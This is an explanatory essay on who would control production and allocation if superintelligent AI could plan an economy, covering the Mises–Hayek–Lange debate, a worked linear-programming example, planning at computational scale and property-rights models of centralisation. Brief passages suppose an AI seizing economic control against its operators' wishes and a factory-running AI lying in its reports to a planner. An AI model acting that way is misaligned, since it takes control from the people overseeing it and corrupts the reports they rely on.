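# Economic governance of superintelligence: who would control production and distribution

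## What does it mean to control an economy's coordination and allocation?

The economic governance of superintelligence is the question of who would decide what an economy produces and who receives it, once AI systems could make those decisions better than people do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans, and human organisations, at almost all cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Writers on the subject draw on a long argument among economists about planning, the theory of why firms exist, and recent work on AI and concentrated power. They use some everyday words, especially "control", to mean quite different things.

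### Two ways to get bread onto a shelf

Getting a sliced loaf to a British supermarket takes wheat, a mill, yeast, an oven, gas, plastic film, a lorry and a driver. Some person or process has to determine whether a field grows wheat or barley, whether flour becomes bread or biscuits, and which household gets the loaf. Allocation means determining which resources go to which uses and which people. Coordination means making the decisions of many people or firms compatible. For example, the mill needs to have flour ready in the week the bakery wants it, and in roughly the right amount. An economy can do one well and the other badly, for instance by delivering bread on time to people who have already eaten.

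One way to coordinate production and allocate goods is through trade among separate owners at market prices. Suppose drought ruins a third of the wheat crop and the price of wheat rises. Farmers who were feeding wheat to pigs switch to maize, a biscuit maker shrinks the packet, millers contact suppliers in Canada, and some shoppers buy rice. None of them needs to know about the drought, and nobody decides who should go without. The Economist's brief *Coase's theory of the firm* gives a real example, from a 2004 book by the economist Paul Seabright, of a shirt made of Indian cotton from American seed, with a collar lining from Brazil and artificial fibre from Portugal. The firms in that supply chain followed market prices, and no authority ran it.

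The other way is instruction inside an organisation. When the rolls line at a bakery is quiet and the sliced-loaf line is behind, a manager moves two people across without anyone bidding for them. The British economist Ronald Coase, in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), pointed out that economic theory had left this out. A worker who changes department goes "because he is ordered to do so", not because of relative wages. Coase argued that firms plan all the time, in reply to people who objected to economic planning on the grounds that price movements already solve the problem. Central planning extends this method to a whole economy, with one authority deciding allocation instead of separate owners trading with each other. Economists have disputed for a century whether that can work as well as prices do.

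Real economies mix the two methods, and the parts run by instruction can be very large. Amazon takes 1.5 million people to run, according to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's essay for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. An allocating AI, meaning an AI system whose decisions determine where a large share of an economy's resources go, could fit either method. It could issue instructions as a planner would, or it could make the choices for thousands of firms that still look like separate traders.

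### Income, ownership, control and market share

In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which rules on mergers in Britain, let Associated British Foods (ABF), the owner of Kingsmill bread, buy its rival Hovis. According to Food Manufacture's *CMA makes final decision on ABF-Hovis merger* (2026), the purchase would give ABF an estimated 35% of the UK bread market. ABF may have less power over the bread supply than that share suggests. The CMA reached its decision after evidence that ABF's bakery business had long been losing money, despite selling a lot of bread. Both companies also bake own-brand bread for the big supermarkets. Although the baker owns the equipment, the supermarket sells this bread under its own name and can give the contract to another baker.

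Even identifying a company's owner can take some work. In the CMA's *Summary of final report* (2026), the ultimate owner of Hovis is a partnership, Endless LLP, and the buyer is a subsidiary, ABF Grain Products. Neither is likely to decide what the bakeries make each day.

Income, ownership, market share and control rights are separate things. Income is the money an asset yields to someone. Ownership is legal title, including the right to sell. Market share is one seller's fraction of all sales. A control right is the right to decide how an asset is used wherever no contract or law has settled it. A bakery's lease can fix the rent and the opening hours, but no lease covers everything. When flour doubles in price, whoever chooses between smaller loaves and more expensive ones has control.

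Imagine a town with a hundred bakers, each with one shop and one per cent of sales. Any of the four can gather in one place while the other three stay spread out:

| What gathers in one place | How it happens | What stays spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Income | All hundred bakers sell most of their future profit to the same investor, who gets no vote | Ownership, control, market share |
| Ownership | One family buys every shop and grants the bakers 99-year leases at a token rent, with freedom to bake what they like | Income, control, market share |
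| Control | All hundred bakers sign over their purchasing, recipes and prices to one software operator for a small fee | Income, ownership, market share |
| Market share | The bakers merge into a cooperative that sells nearly every loaf in town; they split the surplus and vote on what it does | Income, ownership, control |

The software arrangement deserves particular attention because it would not show up in ordinary statistics. A regulator who measured sales would find a hundred small competitors, and a tax inspector would find a hundred modest incomes, even though one operator would decide where the town's flour goes.

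How much power that gives the operator depends on whether the bakers can leave. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". The operator has very little power if a baker can cancel the software and go back to her own recipes the next day, but a lot if she has forgotten how to order flour or her suppliers now deal only with the software. The table also shows each arrangement at only one point in time. An investor who takes most of the profit will soon want a vote, and an operator who sets everybody's prices can raise the fee. Concentration of one kind tends to lead to the others, though it may take years.

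The AI industry already has arrangements like these. *Follow the CAPEX*, by the technology investor Charles Fitzgerald (2026), reports that Meta is putting up 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas and will lease the buildings, starting in 2028 and 2029. On a list of data centre owners, Meta would count for a fifth of these, but as the tenant it will presumably decide what all of the leased machines do.

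### Who could hold control

In the literature, the holder of this control is a company, a government, or the AI itself. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or operators intend. The company and government cases both assume an AI that obeys its operators, since a chief executive or minister whose AI ignored instructions would not be in control. Better alignment alone therefore does not prevent control from becoming concentrated in human hands, and it may make that easier. 80,000 Hours argues that people who want power may hesitate to seize it with an AI they suspect is misaligned, because the AI might turn on them.

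"A company" and "a government" are shorthand, too, for groups of people who can currently obstruct one another. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, and officials can delay carrying out orders. As AI systems replace employees, the number of people whose cooperation an organisation needs could shrink to very few.

An AI itself could gain control in two ways. It might seek power on purpose, against its operators' wishes. Or people might hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until no person could take the decisions back. Neither would require a legal system to let an AI own anything. The situation would resemble the example of the bakers' software, except that nobody behind the software could overrule it.

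The three cases blur into one another. In a scenario that 80,000 Hours invented for illustration, the US government merges the country's AI development into one project under a council of officials and executives. The leading company, "Apex AI", gets only three of the nine seats. But the council's AI advisers all run on Apex's technology, and over time they draft most of the proposals and also evaluate the options. Counting seats would be little help in identifying who is in charge, because the government formally holds control while the company steers the council's decisions through AI systems that most outsiders cannot inspect.

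### How dispersed economic control is now

Hadshar's essay for 80,000 Hours offers the baseline that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Both claims are roughly right but need qualification.

A country's share of world output depends on the exchange rate used. At purchasing power parity, which values the same goods at the same price everywhere, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives China 19.6% of world output in 2025, the United States 14.6% and India 8.2%. At market exchange rates, the United States accounts for about $32.6 trillion of the world's $128 trillion in 2026, or 25.5%, slightly over Hadshar's line. The market-rate figure is probably better for judging who can outbid whom for chips on a world market. Both measures overstate what any government directs, because a country's output is the sum of what millions of separate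 people and firms produce.

For companies, Hadshar divided Walmart's revenue of $680 billion by a world output of $110 trillion and got 0.6%. Amazon has since overtaken Walmart, with 2025 revenue above $700 billion according to Fortune (2026), but the result is still about 0.6%. Amazon's real share of world output must be smaller, because revenue includes the value of what a company buys from its suppliers. Suppose a farmer sells the wheat for a loaf at 20p, the miller sells the flour at 30p, the bakery sells the loaf at 80p and the shop sells it at £1.20. Their revenues add up to £2.50, but national accounts count the loaf once, at £1.20. The same caution applies to the combined revenue of the 500 largest companies, which Fortune puts at $43.1 trillion, more than a third of world GDP. Those companies employ 70.2 million people, under 1% of the world's population.

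Human labour is the largest block of dispersed control over the economy. 80,000 Hours estimates that about half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, goes to pay for it. Each worker controls very little, but nobody else can use their labour without their agreement, and billions of people have labour to offer. Much of today's dispersal of control depends on this, and AI that could do the same work would weaken it.

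Capital here means productive assets such as factories, robots, data centres and software, and ownership claims on them. As they invest in AI, Amazon ($220 billion), Alphabet ($195–205 billion), Microsoft ($170 billion) and Meta ($135–145 billion) expect to spend a total of $720–740 billion on new capital in 2026, by Fitzgerald's tally of their forecasts. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, calls this nearly three times the level of two years ago. Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027. Those four firms and Oracle have made longer-term commitments of more than $3 trillion for data centres, leases and energy, over $1 trillion of it from Alphabet, according to a Bloomberg count reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*.

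Some of the $720–740 billion is not AI spending. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud-computing arm. The full amount is under 0.6% of world output, but it is unusual for four boards to decide on that much spending. The boards also face financial limits. Fitzgerald calculates that the four firms' combined free cash flow, the money left over after investment, fell by 70% in a year to about $62 billion, and in the latest quarter it was negative at three of them. Firms with negative free cash flow have to run down savings or raise money from outsiders, who can refuse.

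Further up the supply chain the shares are much higher, though they are shares of different things. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia's figure is a market share, and once Nvidia has sold a chip, the buyer generally chooses what to run on it. TSMC's is a share of production, which could matter a great deal in a shortage, when someone has to decide whose orders to delay. The figure for the three cloud companies comes closest to control in the sense used here, but it still overstates their control because they rent much of their capacity to customers who choose what to run.

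Control over the economy as a whole is still widely spread, but control over the inputs to AI is concentrated. The worry is that if AI came to do most of the work and make most of the decisions, control over the whole economy could become concentrated too.

### The case for early rules

People who want to prepare for that possibility rely on an argument with four steps:

1. AI makes central direction feasible. One system could allocate a large economy's resources as well as prices do, or better.
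2. Central direction concentrates control. Whoever commands the system makes choices that now belong to millions of owners, managers and workers.
3. Institutional checks could limit that control. An institutional check is a rule or body that can block, reverse or penalise a decision by whoever holds power, as the CMA could have blocked the sale of Hovis.
4. Those checks must exist in workable form before the technology arrives, because afterwards the holder of control could prevent them.

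Either step could hold without the other. Even if prices work better than any planner, however intelligent, control could still concentrate in an ordinary market economy if AI replaced workers and the income that now pays for labour went to the owners of AI. And if central direction works very well but hundreds of rival firms each own a system capable of it, control may not concentrate.

Even if a check is necessary, it may be better to design it later, when people know what it has to restrain. In its essay, 80,000 Hours sees a real risk that AI will advance too fast for societies to adapt, but advises most people to keep the problem in mind for now rather than work on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire.

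## Could a superintelligence allocate resources better than prices do?

The case for early rules starts from the claim that one AI system could allocate a large economy's resources at least as well as prices do. Economists have argued over versions of that claim since 1920, first with a ministry as the planner, later with a computer, and now with AI. Opponents of planning have raised four difficulties: the calculation may be too big, people may have local knowledge that they cannot pass on, some facts may not exist until firms compete and take risks, and people may lie to the planner. Greater intelligence would help a lot with the calculation but much less with some of the others.

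### From Mises to Hayek

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Mises imagined a state that owns every mine and factory but lets citizens trade the goods it hands out, perhaps using money. Factories never buy or sell machines or coal, so these have no prices. Mises thought planners would therefore be unable to judge, for example, whether to use a river for electricity or extend a coal mine. If the dam takes more concrete and the mine takes more labour, planners need prices to add up the concrete and labour and see which project costs less. Mises accepted that planners could decide what they wanted, but denied that they could find the cheapest way of getting it.

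The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) that a planner could find prices without private owners. A planning board would announce a price for every input and adjust it in response to shortages and surpluses. If factories asked for more steel than there was, the board would raise the price of steel, and if steel piled up, it would lower the price. Managers would have to produce as cheaply as they could at the announced prices.

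Lange returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market*, which Kowalik (2018) dates to 1967, two years after Lange's death. By then Lange thought the board could skip the trial and error, put the equations on a computer and have the answer "in less than a second". But he expected some problems to be too large for any computer, and he wanted to keep the market for consumer goods. He thought computers could do something markets never had in long-term investment. Today's prices reflect today's conditions, and a big investment changes those conditions, as when people started wanting television sets after there was a television industry.

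*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) grants that a mind with all the relevant information would face only a problem of logic, but argues that no such mind exists. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local. People have it about their own circumstances, and it is often hard to put into words. Prices let people act on one another's local knowledge without having to learn it themselves. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it without needing to know what caused the shortage.

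Hayek also conceded a point from the planners' mathematics. Even a single mind that knew everything about a small economy, he wrote, would have to attach a number to each scarce resource and constantly use those numbers.

### A plan with two products

Suppose a planner has 10 units of steel and 18 units of electric power. A tractor takes one unit of each. A refrigerator takes one unit of steel and three of power. The planner counts a tractor as worth 3 and a refrigerator as worth 5. With x tractors and y refrigerators, the task is to

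maximise 3x + 5y, subject to x + y ≤ 10 (steel) and x + 3y ≤ 18 (power).

Mathematicians call this a linear programme, because doubling the output doubles both its value and the inputs it needs. Such a problem always has a best plan at a corner, where two limits meet, so the planner has to compare only three plans (a fourth corner makes nothing at all):

| Plan | Steel used | Power used | Value if tractors count 3, refrigerators 5 | Value if tractors count 5, refrigerators 3 |
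|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tractors, 0 refrigerators | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 6 tractors, 4 refrigerators | 10 | 18 | 38 | 42 |
| 0 tractors, 6 refrigerators | 6 | 18 | 30 | 18 |

At the original weights, the best plan is 6 tractors and 4 refrigerators, with a value of 38. If the planner had an eleventh unit of steel, the best plan would be 7.5 tractors and 3.5 refrigerators, with a value of 40. The increase of 2 is the shadow price of steel, which is the gain in the plan's objective from one more unit of a scarce input. An extra unit of power instead would have added 1.

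With these two shadow prices, an engineer can assess a new product without knowing anything about tractors or refrigerators. Suppose the engineer proposes a plough that takes two units of steel and one of power. Those inputs are worth 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 elsewhere in the plan, so the plough is worth making only if the planner values it above 5. Without shadow prices, the planner would have to solve the whole plan again for every proposal. A superintelligent planner would therefore still use something like prices, even if no money changed hands.

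The example also answers part of Mises's argument, since steel got a price without anyone selling it. But the planner must first obtain the weights, stocks and recipes used to calculate that price.

The weights matter most for control. If they are swapped, so that a tractor counts 5 and a refrigerator 3, the best plan is 10 tractors and no refrigerators. Eight units of power go unused, so power's shadow price falls to zero, while steel's rises to 5. The arithmetic is as correct as before. A much smaller change can also eliminate refrigerators. With tractors at 5, the best plan includes four refrigerators if a refrigerator counts 5.1, and none if it counts 4.9. Whoever sets the weights decides who gets nothing, and a more capable planner would only reach the same plan faster. The strongest sentence in the Cosmos Institute essay *AI won’t fix central planning* is that "a reward function can't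 evaluate its own weights", which would hold for an AI of any ability.

A real plan needs weights for the relative value of millions of goods. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered linear programming and, according to *Programming the USSR*, imagined using it for the national economy. He avoided the need for weights by fixing the mix of goods first and then maximising how much of that mix the economy made. The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that somebody still has to choose the mix. No person can have real preferences over millions of goods, and if citizens vote on a summary, officials fill in the details according to their own preferences.

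AI could help a planner handle the large number of weights it must give to people's wants. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Cosmos Institute quotes, argues that an AI could represent the preferences of very many people in a way no human planner could. It would still have to choose between incompatible wants. Markets also make that choice, weighting each want by the money behind it, and Shalizi is scathing about how much weight this gives to the whims of the rich. Under planning, whoever controls the plan would set the weights instead. Advocates of democratic planning hope to spread that control among citizens.

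Enough abundance would make the weights matter less. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, points out that if an economy could satisfy everybody's wants with resources to spare, people could take what they liked. Every shadow price would then be zero, like the price of idle power in the example.

### How large a plan can a computer solve?

You can work out a plan for two products by hand in a minute, but a real plan is far larger. Shalizi started from an estimate that the Soviet Union made 12 million distinct products in 1983, counting particular types of ball bearing separately. A winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With a thousand places, a number Shalizi thought very conservative, the plan has 12 billion variables.

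The best methods with a guaranteed running time needed a number of steps that grew roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of variables, so a thousand times as many variables means about 30 billion times as much work. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve a 12-million-variable plan in one second. The full plan, with 12 billion variables, would then take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer barely helps, because the work grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Computing only the prices and letting firms trade at them doesn't help either, because no known method makes finding the right prices easier than finding the plan.

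Supporters of planning answered that real economies are sparse, meaning that making any one product directly requires only a small fraction of the others. A loaf of bread, for example, needs flour, yeast and gas. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, Cockshott estimated that a typical product has perhaps a hundred direct inputs. An economy with a million products would then have about 100 million input requirements, while a full table would have a trillion entries. Cockshott, a computer scientist who later developed the case for planning with the economist Allin Cottrell, described a method that repeatedly moves stocks from industries ahead of their targets to industries behind them. He estimated that this would take 10 to 100 billion steps, which the fastest computers of the time could complete in a minute or so at most.

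Shalizi replied that Cockshott had solved the easier problem of adding up the inputs for a plan somebody has already chosen. This seems slightly unfair, since Cockshott's method does share out limited stocks. But it takes the target mix as given, such as three tractors for every two refrigerators, and allows only one way of making each product. Kantorovich's factories needed help because they could make the same product in several ways.

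Newer hardware and algorithms can solve some large linear programmes far faster. In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) solved one with 13.6 billion variables, more than Shalizi's Soviet plan has, in 1,905 seconds (about 32 minutes) on 76 graphics processors (GPUs). Most of the difference from Shalizi's thousand years comes from the method. Shalizi's formula gives a guarantee for the worst case, whereas Deza and colleagues make many passes over the table of inputs, each needing little computation, and skip the zeros. Their method works well on some problems and badly on others.

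Their largest problem was also an artificial network of flows rather than an economy, and each of its variables has only about three non-zero entries. A Soviet-sized plan with Cockshott's hundred inputs per product would have around thirty times as many entries, and would need about 2,300 GPUs at the same load per machine. A large AI data centre has far more. It is less certain that the method would reach an answer, because a problem's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. Deza and colleagues also tried the eleven test problems from *PDLP* (2025), which describes the Google solver of that name. A supply-chain problem with 201 million variables took under three minutes on one GPU. A heat-flow problem with 32 million variables took eight hours on eight older GPUs, and they did not solve a harder version of the same size. The supply-chain result is encouraging for planners, but one problem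 is weak evidence about a whole economy.

Linear programmes also leave out fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk uses a crew and a runway however few passengers it carries, and the planner cannot schedule a tenth of a flight. Shalizi notes that no general method solves problems with such costs efficiently at scale. He adds that fixed costs also invalidate the proofs that markets are optimal, and produce monopolies, so the difficulty does not favour prices over planning.

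*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) offers a more sweeping result, a proof that the calculation problem is undecidable: no algorithm can determine, for every possible economy and goal, whether some allocation achieves the goal. But a planner needs only a good plan for one economy. The proof does not rule out an omniscient planner, as the paper acknowledges, and it does not show that prices do any better.

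The computational objection is now the weakest of the four. A superintelligence would presumably find better algorithms and shortcuts, and it would not need a perfect plan to outperform an imperfect market.

### Soviet and Chilean computer planning

Two socialist governments considered using computer networks to run their economies. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov proposed a nationwide network to the Soviet authorities, and the plan worried the CIA enough that it set up a taskforce. Cosmos Institute puts the project's budget at over a trillion of today's dollars. Glushkov argued that the system would pay for itself several times over, but the authorities balked at the price and never built it.

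Chile's Cybersyn system got further than the Soviet network. Salvador Allende's government launched it in 1972, and factories reported to it by telex. Drawing on the historian Eden Medina, Fernández Salguero (2026) explains in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* that the system collected industrial figures in close to real time and used statistics to flag unusual ones. People made the decisions, and only some problems went up to a higher level. The coup of 1973 ended the project. These cases are poor evidence on whether a computed plan can work, since nobody built the Soviet network and Cybersyn did not try to compute an optimal plan for the country.

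### What the people on the spot know

Hayek's examples of local knowledge are ordinary facts, such as a machine that stands idle part of the day, a half-empty cargo ship, or spare stock that could cover an interruption. In 1945 nobody could get millions of such facts to a ministry in time to be useful. A ministry worked from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be the ones that matter. A modern system can take in each machine's log and each ship's manifest without averaging them. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have built an economic model around this change.

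The improvement comes from sensors and networks as much as from intelligence. Cosmos Institute gives the example of a farmer who knows that one field drains poorly in its southeast corner. No AI, however intelligent, can know this without measurements of the field or of something that depends on it. A more intelligent AI could infer more from indirect evidence, such as satellite pictures of the crop, and could tell someone where to put a sensor.

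Some knowledge is harder to record. A Cosmos Institute essay describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a business owner asking for more time on a loan, but could not list the cues. Somebody would have to choose what to record for an AI, perhaps the transcript and the accounts but not the handshake, and that choice requires some of the judgement the AI was supposed to learn. The manager also has a reputation to lose. The essay grants that self-driving cars disproved an earlier argument of this kind, but holds that social judgement is different and that more processing power has no bearing on it.

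This is an empirical claim, and the essay has no data on it. An AI does not need the manager's account of how she decides, or her experience of deciding, to judge loan applications. A bank could test the claim by having both judge a few thousand applications and counting the defaults. The manager's attention is also selective, since she sees the handshake but may miss a pattern across four hundred similar firms. She may still judge better, especially in a small town where she has known the family for years, but the argument from unspoken knowledge does not show that she would.

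In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argued that language models lack the physical experience of a four-year-old, and that centralised AI will trail human experimentation until engineers can encode that experience. On this account, the limit lasts only until they succeed. It also matters more for some decisions than for others, since deciding which bakery should get flour does not require physical experience.

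Control may become concentrated even where knowledge stays local. Hayek argued in 1945 that decisions must be left to the "man on the spot", which then meant leaving them to many different people. But copies of one AI could be on every spot. A copy in each bakery could watch the ovens, talk to customers and decide what to bake, using shadow prices sent from the centre to judge how scarce flour was. Decisions would be as decentralised as Hayek wanted, but whoever set the AI's weights and could replace the copies would still have control.

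### Knowledge that competition creates

Some of the facts a planner needs may not exist yet. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002, translated from a 1968 lecture) describes competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. Cosmos Institute gives the Walkman as an example. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and most of the company opposed it. Co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway in 1979. People came to want it partly because it existed, so no earlier survey could have measured the demand.

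The philosopher Emanuele Martinelli argues that central planning is conceptually impossible. *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* distinguishes agents that find ways to reach a given goal from "proactive" agents that set themselves new goals. In Martinelli's view, entrepreneurs are proactive and AI is not, so a planner that abolishes entrepreneurs cannot replace what they do, however good its AI.

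It is unclear why the origin of a goal should matter so much. If an AI with the goal of pleasing customers proposes a pocket tape player and customers love it, they are as well off as if the idea had come from an entrepreneur's own will. Martinelli's test for success also rules out doing better than the market, because the plan has to give each person exactly the car he or she would have chosen in a free market. A planner would fail the test if it gave a car to someone who could not have afforded one.

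Other sceptics have relied on limits that AI has already passed. Frey wrote that language models "default to statistical consensus", so that one trained in 1633 would have put the Earth at the centre of the universe. But in May 2025, before his article appeared, Google DeepMind had presented AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose programs and automatic tests pick out the best. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Frey also cited scores of about 5% on the ARC reasoning test, but OpenAI's o3 model had already scored over 75% on the test's original version in December 2024.

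Cosmos Institute retells a story from the economist Israel Kirzner, in which a mother with a crying baby pays five dollars for a toy that turns out to be marbles in a plastic container. She could have made it from things in her own kitchen. Kirzner argues that she had the information but was not alert to its use. More intelligence should make it easier to notice what one could do with things one already has.

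A superintelligence might predict much better than Sony's surveys which products people will like, but where demand depends on fashion, on rivals' responses and on what people learn by using the product, it will still sometimes have to make some and see whether people want them. Lange's remark about television sets relies on the same fact. He concluded that planners should decide on big investments as a matter of policy, since current prices are no guide, whereas Cosmos Institute concludes that only entrepreneurs with their own money at risk can make those decisions.

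The Walkman example does not really favor either markets or central planning. Morita overruled his own company, and consumers then decided whether to buy the product. A planner could run the same test if people were free to refuse what it made. But a single planner cannot offer inventors a second, independent source of funding. An inventor whom one investor turns down can try another, and at least some investors will be wrong in different ways. A planner could hedge against its own mistakes by funding ideas it expects to fail, but it would still choose which ones. A more intelligent planner would make fewer mistakes, but it would still be the only one deciding what to fund.

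Frey's history supports having many choosers, at least for new technology. In his account, central coordination works well for catching up, when the techniques are already known, but badly at the frontier. Japan's tightly coordinated car industry was 17% more productive per worker than America's by 1980, but Japanese firms then stuck to hardware while American start-ups moved into software. The Soviet Union built Zelenograd, outside Moscow, as a counterpart to Silicon Valley, but officials directed its innovation from the capital, while Californian engineers changed jobs and ran competing experiments. All of this evidence concerns human officials and executives, who are slow and easily overloaded. An AI could run many more experiments at once, and it might catch up with the frontier so quickly that the distinction matters less, but nobody has tested this.

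Simulations have not tested it either. Fernández Salguero examined a benchmark where a computational planner, a simple market and an improved market each run the same invented economies of 150 sectors, and showed that its design favours the planner. The planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for the simple market and 0.27 for the improved one. But in one typical economy, 40.7% of sectors have no firm, so the market cannot supply their goods. Only the planner uses the table of which industries need which inputs. Innovation appears in the program only as a penalty, so neither the planner nor the firms can discover anything.

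### Truthful reports

A planner depends on what people report, and they may gain from lying. Suppose the manager of the refrigerator factory says that each refrigerator takes four units of power when it really takes three. At the original weights, the planner's best plan becomes about 7.3 tractors and 2.7 refrigerators, and its value drops from 38 to about 35.3. The factory then receives about 2.7 more units of power than it needs, which the manager can save for a bad month or trade for favours. The planner can't detect the lie from its calculations. Shalizi thought there was "no good mathematical way of dealing with this".

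Hayek challenged Lange on an agency problem, the loss that arises when someone acting for another has different aims or hidden information. If managers do not own the factories and the board sets the prices, somebody has to check that the managers chose the cheapest method, which means comparing their costs with those of methods they never tried. Hayek expected this to take an enormous bureaucracy.

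Economists have since found partial remedies. Under a Groves mechanism, each participant's payment reflects how their report affects everyone else, which makes truthful reporting the best strategy, but only under particular assumptions about what people care about. The benchmark that Fernández Salguero examined includes an experiment in which participants who exaggerate lose 0.67 on average, but he points out that this shows only that the penalty chosen for the experiment deters the particular lie being tested.

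AI can help a planner check what factories report. Meters can record how much power a factory uses, and an AI can compare the factory's figures with those of every similar factory. If an AI also runs the factory, there is no human manager with a private reason to lie. But the planner then has to trust the factory's AI to report honestly, which depends on whether it is aligned. If it lies, it may be much harder to catch than a human manager.

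People would still have to reveal what they want. If refrigerators are free and the planner rations them by need, everyone has a reason to exaggerate their need. A price limits this crudely, by making people give up something else to get one. A superintelligence might infer wants from behaviour, but people who know that their behaviour determines their ration will change it, probably with AI advisers of their own, so greater intelligence would also help those who exaggerate.

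### Planning part of an economy

Most of these objections are weaker against a planner that replaces only part of the market. Martinelli explicitly sets partial planning aside. Shalizi accepts that planning works when the planner has good data, a clear objective and a small enough problem, and that more computing power makes larger problems manageable. An AI could allocate electricity, freight and staple foods, where products change slowly and the data are good, and leave new products like the pocket tape player to entrepreneurs. By Frey's account of history, central direction has the best chance in those slow-changing sectors.

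That could be enough to concentrate control, so the case for early rules does not depend on a planner beating prices everywhere. Suppose one organisation in the two-product economy controls only the power, while others control the steel, the factories and even the weights. If it releases 18 units of power, the best plan includes four refrigerators, but if it releases 10, the best plan is ten tractors and no refrigerators. The organisation can cause that change by planning only its own supply.

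## When does AI make it pay to move decisions to the centre?

Central direction could spread without anyone setting out to plan an economy, if firms earned more by taking decisions away from their local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, work out when that should happen. They compare a business whose headquarters owns every branch with one whose managers own their branches, and argue that AI favours ownership by headquarters. Readers can check the mathematics by hand and easily see how much the result depends on each assumption.

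### Why it matters who owns the oven

The model uses the property-rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out in 1986 and Hart and John Moore extended in 1990. The theory starts from the fact that contracts are incomplete. Suppose the manager of a café spends her evenings finding out what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. No contract could describe that work in advance, so she and the café chain have to bargain afterwards over the extra profit. If she owns the café, she can threaten to leave the chain and carry on alone, so the chain has to offer her a good share. If the chain owns it, she would leave with her knowledge of local tastes but no café in which to use it, so she has less bargaining power. Because she can foresee this, she will spend fewer evenings on the work if the chain owns the café.

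The headquarters has the same problem with its own work, such as building an ordering system. Owning the café gives either side a stronger reason to invest, but only one side can own it, so the best owner is the one whose extra effort is worth more. Ownership in this theory includes the control right. The two can separate in practice, as they did for the bakers with the shared software operator, but the model does not cover such cases.

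### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig begin with two managers and one headquarters. The managers can work together only through the headquarters. All three agree on who will own the cafés, then each decides how much effort to make, and finally they divide what they have produced according to the Shapley value. This gives each party the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

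Two numbers describe the business. The coordination gain, λ, is the yield from a manager's extra effort when the headquarters directs both cafés together, divided by the yield when it directs only hers. λ is 1 if the cafés have nothing to do with each other and higher if they can share deliveries and staff. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the one-café yield, from 0 to 1, that the manager could get with no headquarters.

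Suppose an extra hour of effort adds £100 when the manager and the headquarters have only her café, and α is 0.2, so the same hour would add £20 if she worked alone. The three parties can join in six orders. She arrives before the headquarters in three of them, and straight after it, with the other manager still to come, in one. If she owns her café, those four orders contribute £20 × 3/6 + £100 × 1/6, or £26.67, to her reward for the hour. If the headquarters owns both cafés, she adds nothing before it arrives and £100 × λ straight after, which contributes £100 × λ/6. In the other two orders she joins last and gets the same whoever owns the cafés. So central ownership makes her work harder if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

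λ > 1 + 3α.

With α at 0.2, the threshold for λ is 1.6. The headquarters always has a stronger reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above the threshold everyone works harder under central ownership and total output is higher. Central ownership can also produce more below the threshold. At a λ of 1.5, the managers would work less hard for a central owner, but total output could still be higher if the headquarters' own effort mattered enough.

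λ can be high because a business needs many connections. If a hundred cafés all deal directly with each other, they have 9,900 one-way links to maintain, compared with a hundred if each deals only with the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any real business, so we can use their model to work out whether a change favours or discourages centralisation, but not how close an industry is to the threshold.

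### Knowledge that stays with the manager

To represent Hayek's argument about local knowledge, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give each manager a second asset, her knowledge of the neighbourhood. Nobody else can hold it, and her café produces nothing without it. If the headquarters owns both cafés and bargains with one manager, the two of them cannot use the other café without the other manager's knowledge. Owning that café therefore adds nothing, and λ drops out of the calculation. The headquarters has the same reason to invest whether or not it owns the cafés, while the managers have more reason to invest if they own them. Local ownership is therefore better, however large the gains from coordination.

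The result is this clear-cut because it rests on an extreme assumption, that a café is worthless without its manager. A real chain that loses a manager can hire another, who will sell the wrong cakes for a few months and then improve. Most businesses fall between that extreme and a café that anybody could run, and for them a large enough λ could still favour the centre.

### How many cafés can one headquarters run?

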